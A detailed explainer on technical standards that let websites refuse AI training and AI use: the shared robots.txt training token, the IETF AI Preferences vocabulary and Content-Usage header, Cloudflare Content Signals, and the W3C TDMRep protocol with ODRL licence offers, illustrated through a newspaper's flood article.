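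*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post in which John Mueller, who speaks for Google Search to website owners, explained Google's plan. If a site refuses training through the new token and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google will act as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. That older token covers both training and grounding, so the newspaper would also lose its place in Gemini's grounded answers.

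It can avoid this by naming Google-Extended itself:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-Agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

Google treats the second group as the more specific instruction, and according to Mueller's post, sites that specifically allow Google-Extended are eligible to appear in Gemini Apps through grounding. But Google-Extended is a single setting, so by allowing it the newspaper would apparently also let Google train Gemini on its articles, while still refusing the other three companies. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to allow grounding but refuse training, the combination a publisher hoping for readers from AI answers would most likely want.

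AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers in Google Search, have a separate opt-out in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. That setting does not affect training. On its help page, Google refers owners who want to limit the training of the models behind those answers to Google-Extended. A newspaper that wanted its articles out of all of Google's AI products would therefore need both the Google-Extended rule in robots.txt and the Search Console setting.

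Unlike Google, Microsoft lets publishers set separate terms for training and grounding. It will read the shared token for training and has added a grounding preference, which a publisher sets for each page with a tag or an HTTP header. A publisher can therefore refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles (Schwartz, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, 2026). A third setting, DisallowExtended, permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses. The default is to allow grounding everywhere.

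Microsoft will also accept a training preference set on an individual page, which overrides robots.txt for that page. This could help writers and artists whose hosting company lets them edit their pages but not the site's robots.txt, although it applies only to Microsoft.

The change carries a risk for sites that already use Microsoft's older controls. Since 2023 a NOARCHIVE tag has kept a page out of Microsoft's AI answers and its training data. From 1 March 2027 the tag will do neither. Microsoft's own timetable gives publishers a few months to adjust:

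- On 15 December 2026 sites that still use NOARCHIVE or NOCACHE can begin recording a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's counterpart to Search Console.
- On 1 February 2027 Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences as it crawls.
- On 1 March the old tags lose their meaning for training and grounding. Pages with no new preference default to allowing grounding until Microsoft crawls them again.
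- On 30 September the temporary preferences expire.

Sasson reports that when Microsoft detects either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will disregard all the old tags there. If a newspaper put the new grounding tag on only its sports pages in February, its paywalled investigations would lose the protection of their old tags that same month. Since the shared token is itself one of the new preferences, adding it to robots.txt may have the same effect. Sasson advises publishers to write the token group now, and also to convert every old tag before they state any new preference. A site that depends on NOARCHIVE can follow both pieces of advice only if it converts its tags first.

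OpenAI promised to publish details when it implements the signal and said that its existing crawler controls would continue to apply. It did not explain which instruction takes precedence when they conflict. If the newspaper refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot, OpenAI may collect the pages with its training crawler even though it has agreed not to train on them. If the token allows training but a rule blocks GPTBot, OpenAI can't fetch the article from the newspaper's site but might train on a copy from elsewhere. Sasson advises keeping the two consistent until OpenAI clarifies this.

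The word "foundational" may also make OpenAI's commitment narrower than the definition Kelley borrows from the working group, which covers any use of content to modify a generative model's learned parameters. If OpenAI means only the large initial training run, its promise would not cover later adjustment of a finished model, which the definition includes. OpenAI has not said what it means by the word.

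**Anthropic.** Accounts of Anthropic's position differ. Sasson wrote that the company had announced nothing as of 30 October, while Cooper wrote that all four companies had committed to deploy support by 2027. Rijo quotes a message that Kelley, the Anthropic employee who wrote the specification, sent at 15:39 UTC that day, saying that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". Sasson adds Kelley's warning that support across the company's services will take time. Anthropic has therefore said, through Kelley, that it is building support, but it has not promised to finish by any date. Cooper's deadline is also firmer than OpenAI's wording, "the coming months", which could extend past the end of 2027 on a strained reading.

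### Standing of the draft

Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF, and Cooper notes that people submit more than 1,000 a year. Kelley marked this one as intended for the standards track, but that only shows Kelley's goal for it. The IETF lists the draft with no publication stream and a notice that the IETF does not endorse it. The working group's two drafts, on vocabulary and attachment, are further along because participants reached rough consensus to pursue them. The group could adopt Kelley's draft, add its method to the attachment draft, or take no action on it.

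By 6 November it had done none of these. The IETF's archive of the group's mailing list shows that four participants replied to Kelley in the first week, including Cooper and Mark Nottingham, who circulates the group's agendas and minutes. It shows no call for adoption or revised draft. One participant, JF Farny, had started two threads on questions that a reader of the file would need answered. One was about the difference between no preference, a default of "allowed" and a preference in favour. In the other, Farny asked which party a reading of robots.txt binds, and for how long, which matters when one company fetches a page and another trains a model on it.

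On 25 November, Nottingham (2026) raised competition law with the group in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*. Standards groups have to watch for this issue whenever competing companies agree on a common practice.

None of the four companies had implemented support for the signal when Kessler wrote on 6 November. Up to 30 November, Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation lists the October note that it intended to support the signal and a new page explaining Google-Extended, added on 24 November, but no launch. Kelley's draft will expire on 3 May 2027 unless someone renews it. If Google and Microsoft keep to their dates, they will be reading the token by then.

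That is why Cooper thinks the lack of formal status may not matter. If the largest companies read the token and site operators add it to their files, it could become the de facto way to refuse training, whatever the working group decides. These four companies seem likely to read it, but Meta, which ran one of the busiest AI crawlers in Cloudflare's 2025 figures, did not join the announcement. Technical SEO News, Sasson's outlet, reports that Meta's new business terms, also dated 30 October, give the company the right to crawl and train on the sites of businesses that use its products.

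The second condition is harder to meet, because most site owners never edit robots.txt. Kessler expects more sites to refuse training now that one group of lines is enough. This is plausible for news publishers, who already maintain long lists of crawlers. Lawenda's findings suggest that for small sites, the defaults of hosting and shop platforms will decide whether they refuse. Shops on Shoptet, for example, will not get the token until Shoptet changes its template or adds a second signal to it.

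Cooper also criticizes the draft for offering nothing equivalent for search. Google and Microsoft together account for almost the whole web search market, and Cooper argues that they could have made it simple for any site to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". The method would allow this, because Kelley's abstract describes policy tokens as "per-purpose", so a search token would need a new name and definition but no new syntax.

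Mueller writes that the opt-out starts with training alone so that website owners can use the IETF's training definition while discussion continues on the rest of the vocabulary. That explains the lack of a grounding token, since the group had not settled that category, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving out a search token, since the group had mostly agreed on search. Without a search token, a site has to permit search by allowing each search engine's crawler. At Google, that permission also covers AI Overviews unless the owner uses the separate setting in Search Console.

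## The IETF's common vocabulary for AI uses

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been trying since early 2025 to agree on a set of terms that covers search as well as training. The newest version of its vocabulary draft, by Keller and Thomson, is dated 14 September 2026. The newest version of its attachment draft, by Illyes and Thomson, which covers the header and the robots.txt line, is dated 19 August. Because the drafts are separate, other formats can use the vocabulary without the header or the robots.txt line. For example, the designers of an image format could store the same choices in their own syntax, as long as they publish an unambiguous mapping between that syntax and the vocabulary.

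### Training, AI use and search

The September vocabulary has three categories, each with a short label. Keller and Thomson call the thing being used an "asset", meaning any digital file or stream of data.

- AI training (train-ai) is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model".
- AI use (ai-use) is giving an asset to a generative model as input, unless the user directly provided it. Grounding belongs here.
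- Search (search) is using an asset in an application whose primary purpose is to "select assets and direct users to the location of those assets".

To count as search, a result has to link to where the asset came from, and any excerpt has to help people judge whether the result is relevant. A search engine may translate an excerpt or read it aloud, but writing a summary does not count as search. The search category also overrides the other two. If the newspaper refuses training but allows search, a search engine may still train its ranking models on the flood article, provided that it uses those models and their outputs only for search as the draft defines it.

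A newspaper that wants links but no AI answers or training could therefore write "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y". It could not have written this under the August version, which had no category for AI use.

| Version | Training | Search | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model | A link, with excerpts only if they are verbatim | None |
| August 2026 | Changing a model used to generate content | An application that mainly directs people to assets, with a link and excerpts that show relevance | None |
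| September 2026 | The same, minus models used only for non-generative tasks | The same, and it overrides the other categories | Input to a generative model, unless the user directly provided it |

The training definition has narrowed since the spring. At a meeting in Toronto in April 2026, participants chose between a definition limited to generative models and one covering AI models in general. Some worried that the broad version would include harmless tools such as spam classifiers. Others feared that, under the narrow version, a company could train a model for a non-generative purpose and later use it to generate text. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a strong preference in the room for the broad definition, but both later versions cover only generative models. Under the September text, the newspaper's refusal would not stop a company from training a spam filter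 on the flood article.

The new text partly addresses the bait-and-switch concern. Whether a model counts as generative depends on how people use or offer it, not on what its makers designed it for. A classifier that its owner later sells as a writing tool would become a generative model at that point. The draft does not settle whether the earlier training would have gone against the newspaper's preference.

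The September draft uses the phrase "learned parameters", which may leave another gap. Low-rank adaptation, a way to specialize a model with relatively little computation, usually trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so a company could argue that it has not modified the model. In Toronto the group agreed to avoid terms like "learned parameters" to prevent loopholes, and one participant suggested a note that the category includes low-rank adaptation, but the draft does not contain that note.

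Keller and Thomson also added a passage that would require anyone who distributes a trained model to pass on the preferences attached to its training material. Without such a rule, a search company could publish a ranking model trained on pages under the search permission, and others could adapt it to write text. The editors list the passage as an open issue, so it may be dropped.

### The header and the robots.txt line

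The Content-Usage header applies to the content of one HTTP response. When the newspaper's server sends the flood article with "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", the preference covers the text in that response. A crawler fetches the photograph in a separate request, so the photograph needs its own header. If the newspaper rewrites the article the next day, it can send the new version from the same address with a different preference.

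Requests can include the header too. A freelancer who uploads a photograph to the newspaper's server could attach a refusal to the upload, and the server could copy it into every response that later delivers the picture. This would let the freelancer express a refusal without controlling the server, but only if the newspaper updates its software to copy the header.

In robots.txt, a Content-Usage line belongs to a group, like an Allow or Disallow line. Suppose the newspaper publishes this file:

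```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y

User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /archive/
```

Most crawlers use the first group. Its line without a path covers the whole site, and its line for /press/ covers the press releases. No preference applies to pages under /drafts/, which these crawlers may not fetch.

GPTBot has its own group in the newspaper's file, so the file gives it no preference about the pages it may fetch. A publisher that lists 15 AI crawlers by name would have to put the Content-Usage line in each of those groups. Kelley's policy token avoids this repetition by having its own group.

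If the longest match replaces the shorter rule entirely, as it does for Allow and Disallow, the newspaper has allowed training on its press releases but no longer states any preference about search for them. Illyes and Thomson's example doesn't resolve this, since each of its lines mentions only training. A publisher can avoid the problem by repeating every preference in the more specific line.

If two Content-Usage lines have the same path and contradict each other, the refusal wins. This is the opposite of the rule for fetching, where Allow wins a tie.

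### From a line of text to an answer

A crawler that finds "train-ai=n, search=y" turns it into one answer for each category:

1. It parses the text as a dictionary, a format that the IETF already defines for HTTP headers. The result is two pairs: train-ai with the value n, and search with the value y.
2. It goes through the categories that the vocabulary defines and looks up each label. A value of y means allowed, n means disallowed, and anything else means unknown.
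3. It gets "disallowed" for training, "unknown" for AI use, because the label is missing, and "allowed" for search.

Anything the crawler cannot interpret also becomes unknown. If the newspaper's editor writes "train-ai=no, search=y", the line parses correctly, but "no" is neither y nor n, so the training preference is unknown while search remains allowed. If the editor writes "Train-AI=n, search=y", the whole line fails to parse because a dictionary's labels cannot contain capital letters, and both the training refusal and the search permission are lost. When a label is repeated, only the last value counts, so "train-ai=n, train-ai" leaves the training preference unknown because the second label has no value.

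The editor would get no warning in any of these cases. Keller and Thomson do not treat most of them as errors, so a crawler built for three categories can skip an unfamiliar fourth and still read the rest. But a typing mistake in a refusal makes the preference unknown. The draft does not specify what a company should do then, so the company may treat the article as available for training.

A crawler may also find several statements about the same article. Under Keller and Thomson's rule, a refusal for a given category overrides any permission for it, and a permission overrides silence. The order in which the crawler finds the statements does not matter.

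Suppose the newspaper's robots.txt has the line "train-ai=n, search=y" for the whole site, and the server sends the flood article with the header "Content-Usage: train-ai=y, ai-use=n". The newspaper also has a contract that lets one AI company train on its articles but has no terms on AI answers.

| Use | robots.txt | Header | Result for everyone else | Result for the company with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
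| Training | Disallowed | Allowed | Disallowed | Allowed by the contract |
| AI use | Unknown | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Search | Allowed | Unknown | Allowed | Allowed |

The contract changes only the first row, because training is the only use that it permits.

The newspaper may have intended the header as an exception that would let anyone train on this one article, but the rule prevents that. In February 2026 Thomson answered a question about such conflicts by pointing the group to this rule. According to a thread reproduced in a message from a list member named Tyler, another participant replied that a header is more specific than a robots.txt path, because the path also matches every longer address that begins with the same characters. The participant argued that site operators would have more flexibility if they could use both levels. The September draft keeps the simple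 rule, which protects a freelancer whose refusal conflicts with a newspaper's permission. The newspaper loses little, since it can write its exception as a path in robots.txt instead.

In Toronto, a participant proposed that a website's terms of use should legally prevail over its preferences. Others objected that a site writes its terms of use alone, whereas two parties negotiate a contract, and that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal documents. The draft gives terms of use no special rank and notes only that preferences are without prejudice to applicable law.

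### Why search is hard to define

Publishers most often ask for a way to stay in search results while refusing everything else that AI companies do. This is difficult because search engines are AI systems too, and they train models to rank pages and run models to interpret queries. In March 2026 Mark Nottingham, one of the group's two chairs, told a meeting that essentially all search now has "AI under the covers", according to minutes published by the IETF (2026).

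If a search engine obeyed a refusal of AI training literally, it could not use a publisher's pages to improve its ranking system and might not rank them properly. Some participants feared that publishers who refused training would drop out of search results, and saw this as an imbalance of power. One participant in Toronto warned that, under a broad search permission, a search company could use publishers' pages to train general-purpose models and call it search. Others disagreed about whether a search engine without generative features needs to train models on the pages.

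The difference between search engines and chatbots is also fading. A results page may open with a paragraph written by a model, and a chatbot may answer with a list of links. An early definition therefore split applications into parts. The search preference would cover the parts that direct people to the source, but not a summary on the same page. However, the linked pages can also influence the summary, so a search company might not be able to separate the two.

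The IETF's *AIPref Design Team Meeting Notes* (2025), from a July 2025 meeting in London, listed search as a term that needed more discussion, while the AI and generative-AI terms got little discussion. That summer the draft also had a catch-all category, first called text and data mining and then automated processing. Search was a subset of this category, according to Open Future (2026), so a publisher could in effect refuse everything and then make an exception for search. Supporters wanted the broad category because it would cover uses that were still unforeseen, as AI training once was. Opponents worried about unintended consequences. IETF slides from that November record "no resolution".

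### A failed last call and the attempts that followed

The IETF approved the group's charter on 7 January 2025 and set an ambitious August deadline for finished drafts, in part because the European Union was writing a code of practice for AI developers. At a meeting in July, the group still aimed to submit the drafts the next month. The IETF's *AI Preferences* minutes from that meeting describe the goal as something "good enough to be shipped quickly" rather than perfect.

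In September the chairs held a working group last call to decide whether the vocabulary draft was ready to leave the group. Nottingham (2025) was still handling replies on 10 September, and the call closed on the 18th without consensus. On 23 September the group's IETF page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, recorded a new deadline of August 2026 for the drafts.

To get around the problem of AI inside search, Microsoft proposed keeping a preference about training generative models but otherwise regulating only what an application displays. A search engine could process an article internally however it liked, but the publisher would decide whether the article could contribute to the answers people see. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes how discussion at a meeting in Zurich in October 2025 moved in this direction, from categories based on what goes into a system to categories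 based on what comes out.

The approach has a practical advantage because a publisher can look at a results page but can't see inside a search company's servers. It works well for a list of links, where the software that ranks pages is separate from the software that displays them, but less well for a chatbot. If a model reads the flood article to decide how to answer a question, information from the article can reach the answer even if the system never quotes it. The group also had to decide whether "output" means what a person sees or anything one program passes to another, which matters when the recipient is an AI agent.

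By November the group was "back to square one", according to an unofficial IETF *Session Summary* (2025). In March 2026 Nottingham reported that the output category had seemed promising in Zurich but had since drawn criticism. According to the machine-written IETF *Session Summary* (2026) of the same session, which is not an authoritative record, the proposal "fell apart under scrutiny".

**Requiring a verbatim excerpt and a link.** Microsoft's proposal also had a narrow option for publishers who wanted traditional search results. Under it, an application could show a page only as a verbatim excerpt with a link back. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 draft dropped the general output category but kept this rule as its definition of search. It is the easiest definition to check, because anyone can compare an excerpt with the original page.

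The verbatim requirement also forbids too much. A search engine could not translate an excerpt for a reader who doesn't know the language. In Toronto, one participant argued that search preferences should not regulate translation, and another that small rewrites can help people navigate. A third warned that a ban on generative features could prevent a search engine from cropping images intelligently or matching queries by meaning. Participants voted 75% to 25% to remove "verbatim". Two cautioned that any replacement would need a precise definition, since a loose allowance for changes could let summaries back in.

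That vote was a rough measure of opinion. EDRLab, a European digital publishing organization that took part, reported that about 30 people were in the room and more attended remotely. They represented the media, AI and search companies, and public-interest groups, and most were Americans with a background in web technology. The IETF minutes list the result as a preliminary decision that needed confirmation on the mailing list.

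The present definition **judges an application by its purpose**, an approach the chairs had encouraged since March. If an application exists mainly to send people to the source, the technology it uses doesn't matter. The definition still requires a link and limits excerpts, conditions borrowed from the other two approaches.

A product's purpose is harder to check than whether it quotes verbatim. In Toronto, some participants wanted the category to include news feeds, which choose articles without a query, and another warned that a broad definition could also cover television programme guides and recommendation systems. The Keller and Thomson text does not require a query, so a feed that mainly links to other sites would seem to qualify. A product that both links and summarises is harder to classify. Its list of links would come under search and any summary above the list would come under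 AI use, but someone still has to decide whether the product's primary purpose is to direct people elsewhere.

According to the IETF minutes, a participant at the November 2025 meeting suggested sorting uses into search that directs people to the original, use that permanently modifies a model, and use that summarizes without modifying the model. Ten months later, the draft had three similar categories.

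### Grounding and the user's own request

The category for AI use was added back late because it is the most disputed. By the start of 2026 the chairs had removed the contentious terms and were aiming for a "minimum viable product", a small vocabulary that the group could finish. Publishers' advocates in Toronto argued that a vocabulary that left out grounding would not address their main concern. They cited data indicating that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic and sending fewer readers to small publishers. They also complained of answers that damage a publisher's reputation, such as "Frankenstein recipes" stitched together from several sources.

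One participant objected that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Another suggested letting publishers allow AI features only if the answer credits and links to them. The draft has no such option, since a publisher can only answer yes or no to AI use.

The exception for assets that the user directly provides is the part of the definition with the most open questions. Three people might ask a chatbot about the flood:

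- One pastes the text of the article into the chat. This person has provided the asset, so the newspaper's preference does not apply.
- Another asks what happened in the flood, and the system finds and fetches the article. The preference applies.
- The third pastes only the article's address and asks for a summary. The draft leaves this case undecided.

The third case is what user-triggered agents ordinarily do. If pasting a link counts as providing the article, anyone can get around the newspaper's refusal by copying the link, a concern that participants raised in Toronto. If it doesn't count, the newspaper can ask an AI assistant not to summarize a page that a reader has chosen and could read in a browser. That would matter most to people who rely on such tools because they can't easily read the page themselves.

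The group has been arguing about this since the summer. On 31 August, two weeks before the September draft, Nate Hake opened a thread with three scenarios on the IETF's *ai-control* mailing list, and five other participants replied within three days. On 21 October Hake started another, asking why the group was protecting "non-consensual AI 'user' usage". Two weeks later Farzaneh Badiei began a thread on use cases for accessibility.

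The August 2026 deadline, which the chairs described in November 2025 as "still in question", has also passed. The group met online on 21 October 2026, and on 5 November Nottingham was still collecting issues that needed proposals before the IETF's meeting in San Francisco later that month. The next day Nottingham polled the list about another meeting in February 2027. If the group agrees on a text there, the draft must still pass a last call and then be approved by the IETF's steering group.

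### Cloudflare's Content Signals compared

In September 2025, the month the IETF's last call failed, Cloudflare published Content Signals, the vocabulary that Shoptet uses in its template. Content Signals also has three terms, which roughly match the IETF's but differ in detail. A participant in Toronto described its AI input category as designed to be compatible with the IETF's work.

| | IETF draft, September 2026 | Content Signals, September 2025 |
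|---|---|---|
| Training | train-ai: changing the learned parameters of a generative model | ai-train: training or fine-tuning AI models |
| AI answers | ai-use: input to a generative model, unless the user directly provided it | ai-input: input to one or more AI models, including for grounding |
| Search | search: applications that mainly direct people to the source, with a link and no summaries | search: building an index and showing results such as links and short excerpts, with no AI summaries |
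| Values | y and n | yes and no |
| No value given | Unknown | Neither grants nor restricts permission |

Cloudflare's training term, "ai-train", is broader than the IETF's "train-ai" because it is not limited to generative models. A shop on Shoptet's default setting, "search=yes, ai-train=no", therefore refuses to let anyone train a spam filter on its pages. If a company translated that setting into "train-ai=n", the shop would no longer refuse that use, and would not know it.

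The IETF and Cloudflare definitions of search treat summaries, the point that matters most to publishers, the same way, but only the IETF's covers the training of ranking models. Under Keller and Thomson's definition, a search engine may train its ranking models on the shop's pages even if the shop refuses training. Under Cloudflare's, permission for search and refusal of training seem to conflict on this point. Training a ranking model could arguably count as "building a search index", but Cloudflare's text does not address the question.

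Cloudflare's term for AI answers has no exception for material that a user provides. Read literally, "ai-input=no" would cover a reader who pastes the flood article into a chatbot, although that reader would be unlikely to see a signal addressed to programs that visit a site. Cloudflare's wording therefore avoids the IETF's unsettled question about pasted links, but many publishers who use it would probably refuse more than they intend.

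Preferences expressed in Keller and Thomson's vocabulary are only requests. Cloudflare's text, which sites include in robots.txt as a comment, instead presents its signals as a condition of access. It also declares every refusal a reservation of rights under EU copyright law.

A site operator can't move a line from one scheme to the other by changing only the name at the front. If the shop wrote "Content-Usage: search=yes, ai-train=no", an IETF-compliant crawler would ignore the unfamiliar label ai-train and find that "yes" is not a valid value for search. Every preference would come out as unknown. A site that wants both kinds of crawler to understand it has to write both lines:

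```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

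## Policy files at a fixed address and the W3C reservation protocol

The IETF group puts preferences in robots.txt and HTTP headers, which crawlers already request or receive. In 2021, four years before that group existed, a group mostly of publishers took a partly different approach. Their Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) also uses HTTP headers, but a site can instead state its terms in a separate file, at the same address on every site that publishes one.

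### An address any program can try

The fixed address begins with /.well-known/. *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (RFC 8615; Nottingham, 2019) reserves this prefix for files that programs need to find on sites they know nothing about. A new protocol's designer picks a file name and registers it with the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the lists of names that internet protocols share. Programs then look for that name under the prefix on any site.

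Robots.txt is older than this arrangement and stays at the top level of the site. If every new protocol claimed a top-level name too, the names would eventually clash with each other or with a site's own pages. Nottingham concedes that fixed addresses are bad for the web because they take the choice of address away from the site's owner, and offers the shared directory as a way to limit the harm.

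The directory works only at the top of a site, so a file at /news/.well-known/tdmrep.json would have no special meaning. Nottingham decided against a directory at every level partly because programs would make too many requests. The standard also warns protocol designers not to let a file on one host set policy for another. As with robots.txt, the newspaper therefore needs a second file for its image host.

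The ways of attaching terms differ in what they cost the crawler and what they require of the publisher.

| Where the terms are | Extra requests for the crawler | Smallest unit | What the publisher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One per host | A path | Write access to the top level of the site |
| Well-known file | One per host for each format | A path, if the format has path rules | Write access to /.well-known/ |
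| HTTP header | None | One response, including images and PDFs | Control of server settings or code |
| Link header | One for each linked file | One response | Control of server settings or code |
| Page tag | None | One HTML page | The ability to edit the page's HTML |

A crawler about to collect 10,000 articles from the newspaper can check robots.txt and a well-known file with two requests before the server sends any article, an advantage that EDRLab points out. Headers and tags need no extra requests, but they arrive with the article. HTTP allows the crawler to request the headers alone first, but that would take another 10,000 requests.

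A Link header gives the address of a related file. The IETF draft *TCT* (2026), which proposes a machine-readable site map, relies on this header and forbids programs to guess addresses. The site's owner can then put the file anywhere, and sites without one receive no pointless requests. But a program must fetch a page before it learns where the file is. Website Spec, a guide for site builders, suggests combining the two methods by using a Link header to advertise a well-known file.

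The well-known file is usually the easiest option for a publisher to set up. According to W3C's *Technique based on a well known file hosted on the origin server*, it needs no change to the server's configuration, whereas W3C's *Technique based on http headers* describes settings for server software such as Apache, or changes to the site's code. STM (2024), an association of scholarly publishers, gives the file high priority and page tags medium priority, but considers tags useful when a company collects pages with one program and processes them later with another, because the headers may be gone by then.

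Artists whose hosting providers do not let them edit robots.txt probably cannot add a well-known file either. Because the file covers a whole host, anyone who can write to the directory can set terms for everyone who publishes on that host. Nottingham adds that some operating systems hide directories whose names begin with a dot, so an administrator might not notice a file that someone else had planted.

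### How TDMRep works

Laurent Le Meur of EDRLab proposed the TDMRep group at W3C in January 2021. Publishers wanted a machine-readable way to reserve text and data mining rights under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive. In a W3C (2023) presentation, the group described its objective as "blocking a class of robots, not one specific robot". According to a W3C note on the protocol's meaning, the group chose not to extend robots.txt because it wanted to be certain that refusing mining would not affect how search engines indexed a site.

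The current version, which Le Meur (2024), in *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)*, edited, dates from 10 May 2024. It has two properties:

- "tdm-reservation" is 1 if the rights holder reserves mining and 0 if anyone may mine without asking.
- "tdm-policy" is optional and gives the address of a document that explains how to get permission.

Programs must treat any other reservation value as if the publisher had set none. An editor who writes "yes" instead of 1 therefore loses the reservation, just as an editor who writes "train-ai=no" loses a refusal under the IETF draft. An early version also had a value of 2, but the members could not agree on what a program should do if it found a 2 without a policy link. They dropped the value in September 2021, according to W3C's *Minutes, September 7th, 2021* (2021). They also decided that a 1 without a link means the publisher offers no licence.

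If a site has no setting, the group's interpretation depends on where the mining takes place. W3C's *Use Cases* gives the example of an invented online newspaper that has declared nothing. A company can mine it without asking within the EU, but must request permission elsewhere. The requirement to ask outside the EU is the group's reading of copyright law, and companies that rely on fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, would dispute it.

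Suppose the newspaper wants to leave its press releases open to mining, reserve its articles but license them, and reserve everything else without offering a licence. It could publish this file at /.well-known/tdmrep.json:

```
[
  { "location": "/news/press/",
    "tdm-reservation": 0 },
  { "location": "/news/",
    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "https://www.paper.example/mining.json" },
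  { "location": "/",
    "tdm-reservation": 1 }
]
```

A crawler compares each page's path with the locations, from the top of the file down.

| Page | Location that matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| /news/press/launch | /news/press/ | Anyone may mine it |
| /news/flood | /news/ | Reserved, with a licence on offer |
| /puzzles/monday | / | Reserved, with no licence on offer |

The order of the rules matters, unlike in robots.txt. Le Meur's text requires programs to use the most specific match and defines that as the first match in the sequence, although the phrase suggests the longest. If the newspaper moved the rule for "/" to the top, a program reading in order would stop there and treat every page as reserved, with no licences on offer. A program built on a robots.txt parser would still choose the longest matching location. Publishers can avoid the ambiguity by listing the narrowest locations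 first, since both methods then give the same result.

The newspaper can express the same two properties in the HTTP headers of a response, the technique that the specification currently prefers, or in tags in a page's HTML:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The protocol also defines how to embed metadata in EPUB e-books and PDFs, but programs that check files against PDF/A, the archival version of PDF, will report the PDF metadata as an error.

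Le Meur advises publishers to use only one of these methods. If they use several, a program must check the site's file before it starts collecting, then the header of each response, and then any tags or metadata inside the page, e-book or PDF. Each value it finds replaces the previous one, and a missing value changes nothing. If the newspaper's file reserves /news/ but the server sends the flood article with "tdm-reservation: 0", the article is open to mining under TDMRep, but the refusal would stand under the IETF vocabulary.

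This order of precedence helps an author whose e-book carries its own reservation, because that reservation overrides a bookseller's site-wide settings. It does not help the freelancer who took the flood photograph. TDMRep defines no way to embed a reservation in an image file, so the newspaper's settings apply to the photograph too.

The rule about missing values also complicates licensing. Suppose the newspaper wants to exclude one investigation from its licensing offer and sends that page with a header containing only "tdm-reservation: 1". The policy link from the site's file apparently still applies, because the header has not replaced it. To withdraw the offer, the newspaper would have to add a rule for that page above the /news/ rule in the file.

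### A licence offer in ODRL

The policy link can lead to an ordinary web page or to a file in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which W3C maintains for writing terms that software can process. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines a policy as a group of one or more rules. A permission allows an action on an asset, such as an article. A prohibition forbids an action, and a duty requires one. A constraint sets a condition for a rule to apply.

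In September 2021 Tubertini (2021), a member of the TDMRep group, put a policy from the draft specification on a test server. The policy is an offer, written in the same data format as tdmrep.json, and it contains a single permission with three parts:

| Part of the permission | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | tdm:mine | The company may mine the text and data |
| Constraint | purpose equals tdm:non-research | The purpose must be something other than research |
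| Duty | compensate | The company must pay |

The constraint reflects the directive, which gives research organisations their own exception for scientific research. The full policy also identifies the rights holder and gives an email address. The policy is an offer, so a company does not have the permission until both sides agree.

ODRL also allows prohibitions, which are written much like permissions, so the newspaper could add one against republishing the text. But TDMRep advises publishers not to include prohibitions, since the reservation already rules out everything the permission doesn't cover.

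### Why detailed terms are hard to automate

A crawler can act on "tdm-reservation: 1" immediately by leaving the article out of the collection for mining. The policy above requires payment but gives no amount, currency or method, so the crawler can't determine from it whether it may mine the article, and someone at the company has to write to the newspaper.

The constraint is also difficult to check, because it depends on what the program's operator will do with the article. A university might train a model for research, and a company might later sell it. According to a W3C guide to TDMRep policies, a policy can also limit permission by the mining program's location. A company that crawls from one country and trains in another would have to work out which location counts.

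If a policy requires the publisher's consent, the guide suggests that a crawler group the articles it collects by policy address and by "target", an identifier for the collection they belong to, so that it does not send a separate email for each article. In April 2024, Le Meur (2024) warned the group that ODRL does not define "target" in detail and proposed removing it, but the version published the next month kept it as an option.

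ODRL is general enough that people can also express the same condition in different ways. Until November 2021, the TDMRep draft expressed a requirement to contact the publisher as an obligation and a requirement to pay as part of a permission. Le Meur (2021) rewrote both as permissions to simplify the format. Other communities adapt ODRL through profiles, which add their own actions and conditions. According to a W3C guide, software must support a profile's specification to process policies that use it. A program that reads TDMRep policies may therefore be unable to read another industry's.

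TDMRep limits the damage from a faulty policy file by making the policy optional. If a crawler can't open or parse the file, it must assume that it doesn't know the conditions for a licence, and the reservation still applies. The newspaper may lose a sale as a result.

Publishers have tried to state detailed terms before. The Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP) extended robots.txt with instructions such as a limit on how much of a text a search engine could index. According to the TDMRep group's W3C page on earlier schemes, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft helped design ACAP but all declined to adopt it. Only Exalead, a French search engine, implemented it. The news industry's standards organisation, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), took over ACAP in 2011 and turned it into RightsML, now a profile of ODRL. Really Simple Licensing is a newer scheme for stating detailed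 terms.

### Standing and adoption

TDMRep is a W3C Community Group report, and its first page states that it is "not a W3C Standard" and not on the track to become one. Anyone can join such a group without being a W3C member, and W3C's *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group* page states that hosting the group does not imply endorsement. W3C lets participants make licensing commitments for a group's final report, but *Final Specification Licensing Commitments for TDM Reservation Protocol, version 3* lists none. These limits are easy to miss because the specification is on W3C's website and IANA's registry names W3C as the body responsible for tdmrep.json.

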